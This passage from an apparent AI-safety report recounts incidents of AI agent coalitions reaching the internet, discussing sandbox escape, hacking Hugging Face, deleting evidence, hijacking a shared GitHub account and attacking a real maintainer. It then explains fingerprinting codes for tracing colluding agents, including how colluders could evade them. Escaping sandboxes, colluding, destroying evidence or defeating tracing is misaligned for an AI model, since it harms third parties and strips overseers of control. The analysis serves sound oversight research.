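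Together, these traces strongly suggested that the agents belonged to OpenAI, but did not prove it. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson at first would not say whether they did, and pointed out that the researchers had not let the company review their findings before publication. OpenAI then confirmed the incident in a statement on X but, Nolan notes, did not reveal what it had known or when. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained in the statement that it had not handled the wiki activity as a security incident because it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". It denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when.

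OpenAI's confirmation established who was behind the group, but it did not verify each of the 18,000 posts or the activity that investigators later found elsewhere. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened Wikimedia's servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the operator of the affected sites, not OpenAI, discovered this activity. Even if the attribution is right, these agents may be different from those in the group OpenAI confirmed.

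### Why the evidence stops short of single agents

The posters used 3,700 distinct names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), or just under five posts per name. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent could have used a new name on each page, and two copies of a model could easily have both chosen "OpenAIResearcher". Names on the Hugging Face board usually belonged to one agent each, but only transcripts could show whether that was also true on the wiki.

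IP addresses don't reliably distinguish the agents. Willison infers that their web traffic passed through an OpenAI proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of many machines. A website that receives requests through such a proxy may record the same address for hundreds of agents. Task content is also a poor way to tell them apart, because agents with the same questions write about the same things.

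The edit history can show a single act without showing which instance did it. On 19 June, an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that it would survive longer. OpenAI could probably identify the instance by searching its transcripts for the page's name, but an outsider can't tell whether the same instance had also posted answers that morning, or posed as a moderator.

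### Whether the same agents attacked Hugging Face

Von Arx and colleagues believe the wiki group was probably distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated. The published evidence mostly supports this. The wiki agents were looking up facts and met on a public website, while the Hugging Face attackers were trying to break into software and met on a package repository inside OpenAI. The wiki had also been quiet for six days when the attackers' main board started on 8 July.

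The dates are weaker evidence than they look, though. According to the researchers' timeline, OpenAI's agents began to leave each other messages internally on 12 May, the day after an agent first tried to edit a public wiki, so both kinds of message board were in use at the same time for weeks. The resemblance between the "ZZZ" on the wiki's backup page and the "zz" prefix on the Hugging Face board may well be a coincidence, because the "zz" prefix was meant to put messages at the top of a listing, not to protect them from deletion.

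Whether the groups were distinct also depends on what "distinct" means. They were almost certainly different instances, because they had different tasks. They were probably different coalitions, since no published message shows one group working with the other. But they may have run on the same model or on closely related ones. Willison suggests that training might have taught the model which wiki to use, so that new instances could go straight to it. If so, one group could pick up another's behavior without any messages between them. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the wiki activity was earlier, so METR could not have settled the matter.

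### Rebuilding the Hugging Face attack from public links

Public traces of the Hugging Face attack survived too. In September, three people at the start-up Parse learned that agents from the wiki group had tried to use their product in June. They searched public web-scanning tools for more signs of those agents and found a dozen short links of a different kind. Each led to a fragment of code and the address of the next fragment. One chain of fragments joined together to form a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another mentioned OpenAI's package repository. The Parse team and five others published the results on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

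The team collected links that the same service had created around the time of the attack, checked millions of them, and rebuilt more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. It attributed these to the attackers because of their timing and their references to both companies' internal systems. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that the payloads matched ones it already had from its own investigation. This match is much better evidence than a self-chosen name, because an impostor would have needed to know what the attackers had left inside Hugging Face.

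The payloads show that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation, tried to delete evidence, and in one case labelled server resources and credentials "LOOT". But the dataset can't show which agent did any of this. A chain of links shows that its fragments belong together, and sometimes one chain contains the key to encrypted text in another, which suggests that the two had the same author or that their authors cooperated. Someone with OpenAI's transcripts could probably go further by searching them for the exact text of a payload, as METR did with messages on the board.

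Swarm traces calls the release preliminary. The team removed credentials, personal data, user names and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. It also withheld undecoded material and the names of the link services, so readers can study the decoded text but can't easily repeat the collection. Because the agents tried to remove traces of their work, the surviving links may give a skewed picture of the attack.

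### How the UK institute identified ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the advantage of running the agents itself. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff traced the traffic to an agent that had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent was taking part in a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. Staff reviewed every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

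Each run had its own transcript, so AISI could attribute the actions to instances as well as to models. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so the ratio of 17 to two exaggerates how much the models differed.

An outsider who saw only the accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site where most of this happened, would have overcounted the agents in one case and undercounted them in another. The agent behind the malicious code used several fake identities, one of which vouched for another. In a separate run, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a Mythos 5 agent published the access token for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol later recovered the token too, so several instances, running on two companies' models, were then acting through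 one account.

Knowing the exact run also let researchers study the decision behind the worst attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, summarised the transcript up to when the agent was about to submit the malicious code, and had new copies of Mythos 5 continue from there with simulated tools. The original agent had treated the project's maintainer as a character in the exercise, so the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in it. With all 16 included, copies that were asked directly usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but every copy that resumed the task continued the attack. Investigators who question a fresh copy of a model may therefore be misled about what the original instance would do, even if the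 copy has the same record.

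## How fingerprinting codes name a leaker

The researchers who studied the wiki posts had only the traces the agents happened to leave. An overseer who fears a leak can plant marks in advance by giving each agent a different version of a file. Intelligence agencies have long done this with their own staff, and the method became known as the canary trap after Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. Clancy's hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph and gives every numbered copy of the report a different combination of them. He makes the paragraphs lurid so that reporters will want to quote them word for word.

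Suppose the merger company finds ten places in its file where either of two wordings would do, such as "about" and "roughly". At each place, it records one wording as 0 and the other as 1. Ten places allow 1,024 strings, so each of the thousand agents can have its own codeword. If one agent publishes all ten passages unchanged, the company reads the codeword from the leaked text and looks up the agent that received it.

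Two agents can defeat this by comparing their copies. The files are identical except for the marks, so every difference is a mark. The agents can mix wordings from the two copies, which usually produces a string that belongs to neither of them. Because the company has assigned 1,000 of the 1,024 possible strings, the new one almost certainly belongs to another agent. The company would then confidently accuse an innocent agent, even if the colluders had only wanted to hide.

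### The marking assumption

A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords, with a tracing procedure, that still leads to a guilty recipient after this kind of mixing. It depends on the marking assumption, which Boneh and Shaw introduced: colluders can alter only those marks on which their own copies differ. Where their copies agree, they can't tell a marked word from an ordinary one, so they leave it alone. If $x_{ji}$ is the mark that agent *j* holds at position *i*, the set of strings that a coalition *C* can produce is

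$$F(C)=\{\,y : y_i \in \{x_{ji} : j \in C\} \text{ for every position } i\,\}$$

Two colluders holding 0110 and 0011, for example, agree at the first and third positions and differ at the other two. They can produce only 0110, 0011, 0111 and 0010. Each further position where they differ doubles the number of strings they can make.

### Why no tracer can be certain

Even under this assumption, no choice of codewords lets the company always name a guilty agent with certainty, if it has two wordings per position and at least three agents. Boneh and Shaw proved this with an argument about majorities. Take any three agents and write down, at each position, the value that at least two of them hold:

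| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B could have made the bottom row. Where they agree, their shared value is the majority value, because they are two of the three. Where they differ, they can use either value. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C, so a company that finds this string in a leak can't tell which pair made it. Any agent it accuses may be innocent, because the other two could have made the string without it. If the company accuses nobody, a guilty pair goes free. A longer code doesn't help, because the argument works for any codewords of any length.

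More wordings of each marked passage can help. Blayer and Tassa note in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* that certainty requires more wordings of each passage than there are colluders. Škorić and colleagues mention a code that never accuses an innocent user but needs 2*c*² wordings of each passage to withstand *c* colluders. For ten colluders, the company would have to write 200 wordings of every marked passage.

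### How a little randomness helps

A and B can use the majority string only if they can find it, and they don't know C's codeword. Where their own marks differ, the majority value is C's. If the company chose C's marks by fair coin flips and kept them secret, A and B have to guess. With 20 such positions, their chance of guessing every one correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The company still can't be certain, but it can make mistakes as rare as it likes by adding positions. This depends on secrecy, and in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues state as a separate assumption that colluders know nothing about innocent users' codewords except the probabilities used to generate them.

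Boneh and Shaw's code keeps the codewords simple and randomises only the order of the marks. Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, explain how it works. For four agents, the code has three blocks:

| Agent | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company repeats each block many times and shuffles the positions in a secret order. Suppose B is innocent and the other three collude. In both of the first two blocks, A holds a 1 while C and D hold a 0, so the colluders can't tell the two blocks' positions apart. Whatever they do, the leaked copy will have roughly the same share of 1s in both. A clear difference between those blocks is therefore evidence against B, and a clear difference between blocks 2 and 3 is evidence against C.

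The colluders always leave some evidence. Only A has 1s in block 1, so any 1 there identifies A, and only D has 0s in block 3, so any 0 there identifies D. If the colluders avoid both, the share of 1s has to rise from 0% in block 1 to 100% in block 3, and the jump identifies B or C.

This reliability requires very long codewords. If any *c* of *c* + 1 users may collude, the code has 2*c*³ log(2*c*/ε) marks, where ε is the permitted chance of error. For a thousand agents and an error chance of 1 in 1,000, that is tens of billions of marks. Boneh and Shaw combined this code with another to reduce the length for *n* users and up to *c* colluders to the order of *c*⁴ log(1/ε) log(*n*/ε). The combined code is practical for more users, but doubling the number of colluders still multiplies its length by about sixteen.

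### Tardos's code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the length to roughly its square root by making every mark random. The code works like this:

1. The company decides on the largest coalition it wants to withstand, *c*, and the chance it will accept of accusing any given innocent agent, ε. It then prepares 100*c*²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ places for marks, where the brackets mean rounding up.
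2. For each position, it draws a secret bias *p* between 0 and 1. It does this by picking an angle *r* at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a sliver at each end, and setting *p* = sin²*r*. This makes values near 0 and 1 more common than values near one half.
3. For each agent, it chooses the mark at that position by flipping a coin that comes up 1 with probability *p*.
4. When a leak appears, the company looks at every position where the leaked copy has a 1. An agent that also holds a 1 there gains √((1−*p*)/*p*) points, and an agent that holds a 0 loses √(*p*/(1−*p*)).
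5. The company accuses every agent whose total exceeds 20*c*⌈ln(1/ε)⌉.

At a position with a bias of 0.1, only about one agent in ten holds a 1. If the leaked copy has a 1 there, sharing it is suspicious, so an agent that holds a 1 gains √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points. An agent that holds a 0 loses √(0.1/0.9) = ⅓ of a point. An innocent agent's mark is independent of what the colluders chose, so its average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. This average is 0 at every bias.

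An innocent agent's total therefore stays near zero, varying only by chance. The average squared score at each position is 1, so over *m* positions the total typically strays from zero by no more than √*m*. For ten colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing any given innocent agent, the code has 140,000 positions, so this distance is at most 374 points, far below the threshold of 2,800. With 990 innocent agents, the chance of accusing at least one of them is below 1 in 1,000.

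### Why the colluders cannot all look innocent

The code varies the bias because fair coins fail against three colluders who always use the rarer of their marks. All three hold the same mark a quarter of the time, and the leaked copy then matches each of them. In the other three quarters, it matches only one of the three. Each colluder therefore matches the leak at ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½ of the positions, the same rate as an innocent agent. An unequal bias makes this strategy riskier for the colluders, because a mark that few agents hold counts heavily against a colluder who contributes it.

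The marking assumption prevents the colluders from offsetting such gains with losses elsewhere. Suppose two agents collude, and each position has a bias of either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. At a bias of 0.1, both hold a 1 in 1% of positions, where they must leak it and gain 6 points between them. They differ in 18%, where leaking a 1 gains them 3 − ⅓, or about 2.7 points. In the remaining 81%, both hold a 0, so they can't leak a 1, which would have lowered their scores and brought their average back to zero.

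This gives the following average score for the pair, in points per position:

| Bias | Always leak a 1 where they differ | Always leak a 0 where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the pair knew the biases, they could bring the average down to 0.06 by leaking 0s at the low bias and 1s at the high one. But they can't infer the biases from their own copies, because their two marks are equally likely to differ under either. Any strategy therefore gives them an average of 0.30. Nuida and colleagues worked out which sets of biases keep the expected total fixed for larger coalitions, whatever the colluders do.

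With Tardos's biases, the colluders' combined score averages about 0.32 points per position, almost regardless of their strategy. For ten colluders and 140,000 marks, that is about 44,600 points, or an average of 4,460 each, well above the threshold of 2,800. If one colluder contributes less to the leaked copy, the others score more, and at least one always has the average score or higher. In Blayer and Tassa's restatement of the proof, the chance that all of them score below the threshold is less than ε^(*c*/4), which here is 10⁻¹⁵.

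The biases have to stay secret even after the company hands out the files. Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009), in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*, found that if colluders learn the biases, tracing remains possible in theory, but the marks carry much less information about who colluded. They also warn against judging a code by how it performs when colluders take a simple majority or minority vote, because those attacks are far from the strongest and a code that survives them may fail against others.

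### How many marks a file would need

At an error rate of one in a million per agent, ln(1/ε) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The original formula then requires 5,600 marks to withstand 2 colluders and 140,000 to withstand 10. For about 700 colluders, the size of the group that attacked Hugging Face, it requires 686 million.

Much of this length comes from the squared number of colluders, which no better design can remove. Tardos proved that, for reasonable error rates, the length of any code must grow at least in proportion to *c*². Peikert and colleagues had reached a similar bound for a more limited class of codes, and their proof shows where the square comes from. They take *c* + 1 users and consider each coalition that leaves one of them out. At each position, the coalition counts how many of its members hold a 1 and flips a coin whose bias depends on that count. Adding or removing one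 member barely changes the bias, so if the code is too short, all these coalitions have a fair chance of producing the same strings. No user belongs to every coalition, so the tracer, like the company facing three possible pairs, can't be sure that any particular user is guilty.

Later work could only reduce the constant of 100. Blayer and Tassa showed that 85 was enough with the same code and a more careful proof, and their simulations suggested that a value below 8 would usually be enough in practice. They also argued for accepting more misses, because a pirate who escapes once will probably try again. If each leak has a 75% chance of exposing nobody, a distributor will still catch somebody by the fourth leak on average.

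Škorić and colleagues made the scoring two-sided, so that leaked 0s count as well as leaked 1s. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* covers the original one-sided score, and some of the same researchers introduced the two-sided version in later work. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* combined the two-sided score with Blayer and Tassa's proof, reducing the constant to 23.79 for coalitions of any size and towards 4.93 for very large ones. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), no code can have a constant below 2 when the coalition is large, and nobody had yet found a practical code that reached this limit.

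| Colluders | Original constant, 100 | Constant 23.79 | Constant 4.93 (large coalitions only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,600 | 1,300 | – |
| 10 | 140,000 | 33,000 | – |
| 700 | 686 million | 161 million | 33 million |

Codes this long are hard to fit even in films. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video system at about seven marks per minute, so a two-hour film holds around 840. Text may hold more, but not enough to withstand large coalitions. If the merger company could hide one mark in every sentence, it would need 33,000 sentences to withstand ten colluders, which is more than most long novels contain. Also, only the marks in the leaked part can be used. Two leaked paragraphs might contain ten sentences and so ten marks, barely enough to tell a thousand agents apart when nobody colludes.

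Small coalitions are easier to deal with. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) presents a code for up to three colluders that needs only 420 marks for 300 users, with an error rate of 1 in 100 billion. For 100 users and an error rate of 0.9%, 135 marks are enough. A company could plausibly hide that many in a document of ten or fifteen pages. The tracing procedure first scores each user separately, which catches anyone who contributed too much to the leak. If nobody stands out, it lists every group of three whose copies could have produced the leaked one and looks for users those groups have in common.

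Examining groups of agents extracts more information from each mark than examining agents one at a time, but the number of possible groups grows rapidly with group size. With a thousand agents, a computer can search all of the roughly 166 million groups of three, but not the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. The codes in the table above avoid this problem by scoring each agent on its own.

### When the coalition is larger than planned

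The company has to choose *c* before it knows how many agents will collude. If more than *c* collude, the code is no longer guaranteed to catch any of them, but innocent agents are still protected. Their codewords are independent of the leaked copy however many colluders made it, and Blayer and Tassa state this part of the guarantee for coalitions of any size.

In the code for ten colluders, the coalition's combined score stays near 44,600 however many members share it. With 16 colluders, the average is about 2,790 points, just below the threshold. With 40, it is around 1,100, and the company will probably accuse nobody. With 700, it is 64, well within the range that innocent agents reach by chance. If the company accuses nobody, it might conclude that its agents were innocent when the coalition was actually too large for the code.

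Some other designs fail more severely. Furon and Pérez-Freire discuss codes whose biases are ideal for one coalition size, and warn that these codes become unreliable when the coalition is larger than expected. Tardos's biases are slightly worse at any given size but work reasonably well at all sizes, which matters when nobody can predict how many agents will join.

Even when the code works as planned, it is only guaranteed to name at least one colluder. Several may exceed the threshold, but others can stay below it by contributing less to the leak. To find them, the company generally needs further leaks, with new marks chosen based on the earlier leaks, as in *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes*.

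Colluders can also divide their efforts. Joudeh and Škorić (2022), in *Collusion-resistant fingerprinting of parallel content channels*, analysed groups of pirates who copy several television channels at once, where each pirate can watch only one channel at a time. For large coalitions, the pirates' best strategy is to spread evenly across the channels and, within each channel, to copy each mark from a randomly chosen member. But spreading out also helps the tracer, because fewer pirates are mixing their copies on each channel. The information the leaked marks carry about the coalition grows with the square of the number of channels. This result assumes that the tracer knows how many pirates there are, which the merger company would not.

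### Erased and averaged marks

Colluders may destroy a mark instead of choosing between two versions of it, for example by deleting a word on which their copies differ. This gains them little. Škorić and colleagues point out that when each position has two possible values, the tracer can read a missing mark as either one. Nuida and colleagues give a missing mark no points, and in another paper Nuida replaces it with a random value drawn from the secret bias. *Digital Fingerprinting Codes* (Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky, 2003) presents codes that identify at least one member of a coalition that alters or erases marks.

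Colluders can do much more damage if they can erase marks they can't see. In the example with two colluders, a pair that always leaks a 0 where their copies differ gets all of its 0.30 points from positions where both hold a 1. If they could also change those 1s to 0s without knowing where they were, their scores would be zero and the company could not trace them. Rewriting the whole document might do that. Nuida acknowledges that perfect protection for unseen marks may seem impractical, and answers that a conversion technique can make a code withstand a limited number of such erasures, but a complete rewrite would exceed any such limit.

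A secret key protects the marks in films and images. Furon and Pérez-Freire explain that colluders may well notice that two versions of a scene differ, but without the key they can't create a version that none of them received. A text document's marks have no such key, so anyone can write "roughly" instead of "about". For documents, the marking assumption holds only as long as nobody has a reason to make such changes.

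With images and sound, colluders can also average their copies instead of choosing between them. This weakens each colluder's mark, makes the pirated copy look or sound more like the original, and spreads the risk equally among the colluders. The marking assumption does not describe this attack well, because the result at a given position may fall between the two permitted values.

Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, showed that these in-between values can help the tracer. If the distributor has the unmarked original, it can subtract this from the pirated copy and measure what fraction of the colluders held a 1 at each position. In a small example, five users hold these codewords:

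| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distributor knows that at most three users colluded and measures the fraction of colluders with a 1 at each position as 0, ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. Thirds are only possible with three colluders, so exactly three users colluded. No colluder has a 1 at the first position, which clears D. Of the remaining users, only C has a 1 at the fourth position, so C is guilty. Without C, the fractions for the other two colluders are 0, 1, ½ and 0. Both must have a 1 at the second position, which clears E and leaves A and B.

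The distributor has found all three colluders, whereas Tardos's code guarantees finding only one. Jiang and colleagues designed the tracing procedure first and then looked for codes that suited it, which let them serve more users with the same number of marks than earlier codes that also find every colluder. But their model makes tracing easier by assuming that colluders average their copies with exactly equal weights, that the distributor has the original, and that nothing else disturbs the signal. The number of colluders must also be limited. Ten colluders shift each measurement in steps of a tenth, which a distributor might be able to detect, but even slight noise would hide the steps of a seven-hundredth that 700 colluders would produce.

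### From films and documents to AI agents

Researchers developed fingerprinting codes for films, images, software and documents that people might redistribute. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave AI agents individually marked files and tested whether a code could identify a coalition that leaked them. The mathematics would apply to agents too if the same assumptions hold. Whether they hold has to be inferred, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

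Paraphrasing is probably the greatest difficulty. A film pirate can't reshoot the film, but a language model can reword a document in seconds at almost no cost. It doesn't need to compare copies or know where the marks are, so even a lone agent could remove them, perhaps unintentionally, by summarising the file instead of quoting it. The company could instead hide its marks in facts, such as the date of a meeting or the last digit of an estimate. These would be more likely to survive rewording, but the agents would be working from slightly false information. Agents could also round the figures, or average them as pirates average images. The company could also put codewords in text that the agent itself generates, but that has its own problems.

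The codes also assume that colluders don't know the codewords of innocent users. People who receive confidential papers usually keep their copies separate, but agents often share storage, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gained administrator rights over a system that all of them used. A coalition that could read an innocent agent's file could copy that agent's marks wherever its own members' copies differed. That would raise the innocent agent's score, and the bound on false accusations would no longer apply. The company would have to keep each file, along with the list of codewords and biases, where other agents couldn't reach it.

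Even a correct trace identifies the agent that received a copy, which may not be the one that leaked it. In 2008, Elon Musk reportedly emailed Tesla's employees slightly different versions of a message to find out who was talking to the press. Tesla's general counsel then forwarded one version to the staff, which gave everyone a copy they could leak without being identified. An agent that passes its file to a helper as part of its normal work could cause the same confusion. A company using such agents would need a record of these transfers before it could treat a matching codeword as evidence of misconduct.

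The biggest difference between people and agents may be the size of their coalitions. Nuida justifies codes for three colluders partly by the example of secret documents within a company, where it would be hard to assemble a large coalition without anyone finding out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face assembled a coalition of hundreds within days. No document could hold enough marks to withstand a coalition that large. But a coalition can't include more holders of the file than the company gave it to, so giving the file to three agents instead of a thousand would help tracing more than any improvement in the code.

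## Catching further colluders through repeated releases

Even the longest code can guarantee identifying only one colluder from a single leaked copy. Suppose ten of the merger company's agents collude, and nine of them let the tenth publish its own file unchanged. The file carries the tenth agent's codeword and would be identical if that agent had acted alone, so it gives no way to tell the other nine colluders from the 990 innocent agents.

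*On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (Huang and Moulin, 2010) expresses this limit in terms of capacity, roughly the most identifying information that each mark can reliably carry. Under the marking assumption, the capacity for catching every colluder from one copy is zero, so adding marks doesn't help. But if all the colluders contribute equally to the leak, catching all of them is no harder than catching one. The number of colluders a trace identifies therefore depends heavily on how they choose to divide their contributions.

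*Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* reports simulations with 25 colluders among a million users. The colluders' combined score was about 72,000 points whatever strategy they used, and the threshold for accusing a user was 2,345. When they copied each mark from a randomly chosen member, they averaged about 2,900 points each and the tracer caught many of them. When one member supplied every mark, that member received all the points and the tracer caught nobody else.

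Moulin (2008), in *Universal Fingerprinting*, notes that a tracer can define success as catching one colluder or all of them. One name may be enough for the merger company to open an investigation, starting with that agent's transcript. Ending the coalition would require catching every colluder, though catching many would weaken it.

### Tracing in rounds

A distributor needs more leaks to catch the remaining colluders. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing* (Fiat and Tassa, 2001) considers pirates who rebroadcast pay television to people who haven't paid. In dynamic traitor tracing, the broadcaster watches the pirate channel, for instance by subscribing to it, and uses each leaked segment to decide who gets which version of the next one.

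In their most practical scheme, the distributor keeps track of pairs of groups, where each pair must contain at least one colluder. Everyone else belongs to a remainder, which may contain colluders. Each group and the remainder receive different versions. When a group's version leaks, the distributor splits that group in half to form a new pair and moves its former partner to the remainder. If the remainder's version leaks, the distributor splits the remainder into a new pair. If the version given to a group of one leaks, its only member must be a colluder, and the distributor cuts that member off.

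Suppose there are eight agents, A to H, and C and F are colluding:

| Round | Groups, each with its own version | Version leaked | What the distributor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDEFGH | ABCDEFGH | Splits everyone into ABCD and EFGH |
| 2 | ABCD, EFGH | ABCD | Splits ABCD; EFGH becomes the remainder |
| 3 | AB, CD, remainder EFGH | EFGH | Splits EFGH into EF and GH |
| 4 | AB, CD, EF, GH | CD | Splits CD; AB becomes the remainder |
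| 5 | C, D, EF, GH, remainder AB | EF | Splits EF; GH joins the remainder |
| 6 | C, D, E, F, remainder ABGH | C | Cuts off C; D joins the remainder |
| 7 | E, F, remainder ABDGH | F | Cuts off F; E joins the remainder |

In round 8 all six remaining agents receive the same version, and nothing leaks. The distributor didn't need to know in advance how many colluders there were. It also never risked cutting off an innocent agent, because it removed an agent only when that agent alone had received a leaked version.

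Fiat and Tassa prove that the scheme catches *p* colluders among *n* users within *p* log₂*n* + *p* rounds, using at most 2*p* + 1 versions at a time. In this example, the limits are eight rounds and five versions. If the colluders had leaked only C's copies until C was cut off, they would have lasted all eight rounds, only one more than they did.

A scheme needs at least *p* + 1 versions to guarantee that it names all *p* colluders and nobody else. The proof extends Boneh and Shaw's majority argument. With only *p* versions, at least two people in a group of *p* colluders and one innocent user must receive the same version. If the colluders always leak a version shared within this group, any one of the *p* + 1 people could be the innocent user, because each leaked version also went to at least one of the others. Using the minimum number of versions can also take many rounds. Fiat and Tassa's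 simplest scheme needs only three versions for two colluders, but with eight users it could take 46 rounds.

### Removing agents as their scores rise

A dynamic version of Tardos's code needs only two versions of each segment. The distributor scores every user after each leaked mark and cuts off anyone whose total score crosses a threshold. If the leaks continue, the remaining colluders have to supply the marks, so their scores rise.

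The scheme works because the coalition's combined score rises at about the same rate however many members remain. With the two-sided score, the rate is about 0.64 points per mark. In the example with 25 colluders, the dynamic threshold is 2,448 points, so one scapegoat lasts about 3,800 marks and 25 in a row would last about 96,000 marks. In the simulations, the tracer caught the whole coalition in fewer than 95,000 marks, whether the colluders shared the work or sacrificed one member at a time.

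Checking scores continually raises the risk of accusing an innocent user, whose score might cross the threshold briefly and then fall back. The risk at most doubles, because an innocent user's score is as likely to rise as to fall after crossing, so at least half of those who ever cross would still be above the threshold at the end. A slightly longer code compensates for the extra risk. Laarhoven (2013), in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes, Revisited*, shortened the code by ignoring the scores from any segment in which the distributor removes someone.

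These schemes still require guessing the size of the largest possible coalition. A "universal" version avoids this by keeping a separate score and threshold for each possible coalition size, all based on the same codewords. It catches small coalitions much sooner. Colluders do particularly badly against it if they sacrifice members one at a time, because each scapegoat is in effect a coalition of one.

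The table compares the schemes for 25 colluders among a million users. The Tardos schemes allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent and the same chance of missing their target.

| Scheme | Versions of each segment | Segments needed | Colluders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos, one leaked copy | 2 | 109,585 | At least one |
| Dynamic Tardos | 2 | 116,561 (about 92,000 in simulations) | All |
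| Laarhoven's variant | 2 | 114,204 | All |
| Universal Tardos | 2 | 148,457 (about 89,000 in simulations) | All |
| Fiat and Tassa | Up to 51 | About 525 | All, with certainty |

An earlier two-version scheme, from Tassa's *Low Bandwidth Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes*, was far slower. It used a Boneh–Shaw code in each round to work out which group had leaked, and needed about 100 million marks to catch 10 colluders among 100,000 users.

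In *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets*, Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen (2012) propose a compromise in which the distributor assigns users at random to *k* groups and gives each group its own pair of versions. A leaked mark shows which group it came from, and the distributor updates scores only in that group. If the colluders are evenly spread, each group contains 1/*k* of them. The number of marks needed grows with the square of the number of colluders, so each group needs about 1/*k*² as many marks as the undivided users would, and all *k* groups together need about 1/*k* as many. Doubling the number of versions therefore roughly halves the number of marks.

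That saving applies to large coalitions. A random split of 25 colluders into two groups may be quite uneven, so the formula has to allow for about 23 of them in either group. This more than cancels the saving in the guaranteed length. Laarhoven and colleagues point out that combining the division with the universal scheme removes the need to plan for an uneven split.

Knowing the colluders' strategy can reduce the number of marks needed by far more. Laarhoven shows that if the tracer knows, for example, that the colluders always take a majority vote, the number of marks can grow in proportion to the number of colluders instead of its square. A company might learn the strategy by finding the coalition's instructions on a message board. But knowing the strategy helps much less if the colluders copy each mark from a random member, because the number of marks still grows with the square.

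### Whether agents would keep leaking

All the dynamic schemes depend on leaks appearing soon enough for the distributor to respond, and on leaks continuing until it has caught every colluder. Recipients must also keep needing new material, since otherwise cutting someone off achieves nothing. Pay television meets these conditions well because a pirate's customers want uninterrupted service. The proofs and simulations above concern such broadcasts, so what follows about AI agents is inference.

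The colluders need to leak the merger terms only once. They can then stop, leaving the company with no further evidence. Tassa considers it a success to force colluders to become dormant, because this ends the piracy. The company would have less reason to be satisfied, since the dormant agents would still have the file and could collude in something else. Dynamic tracing is better suited to a continuing flow of information, such as daily price forecasts that agents pass to a competitor.

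Even a continuing leak may contain too few marks for the Tardos schemes. In simulations with 10 colluders among 100 users, Laarhoven used a threshold of about 650 points, which a scapegoat would reach after roughly 1,000 marks. If each leak consisted of two paragraphs with ten marks in total, one agent could leak about a hundred times before the company identified it. Fiat and Tassa's scheme would isolate the same agent within eight leaks if each leak showed which version it came from.

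The number of versions is probably less of a constraint for agents than it was for television. In *Sequential Traitor Tracing*, Safavi-Naini and Wang (2000) reject the trivial solution of sending every user a different version because it uses too much bandwidth. But sending a thousand versions of a short text costs a company almost nothing. Each leak would then identify one agent immediately, and ten leaks would be enough to identify ten colluders.

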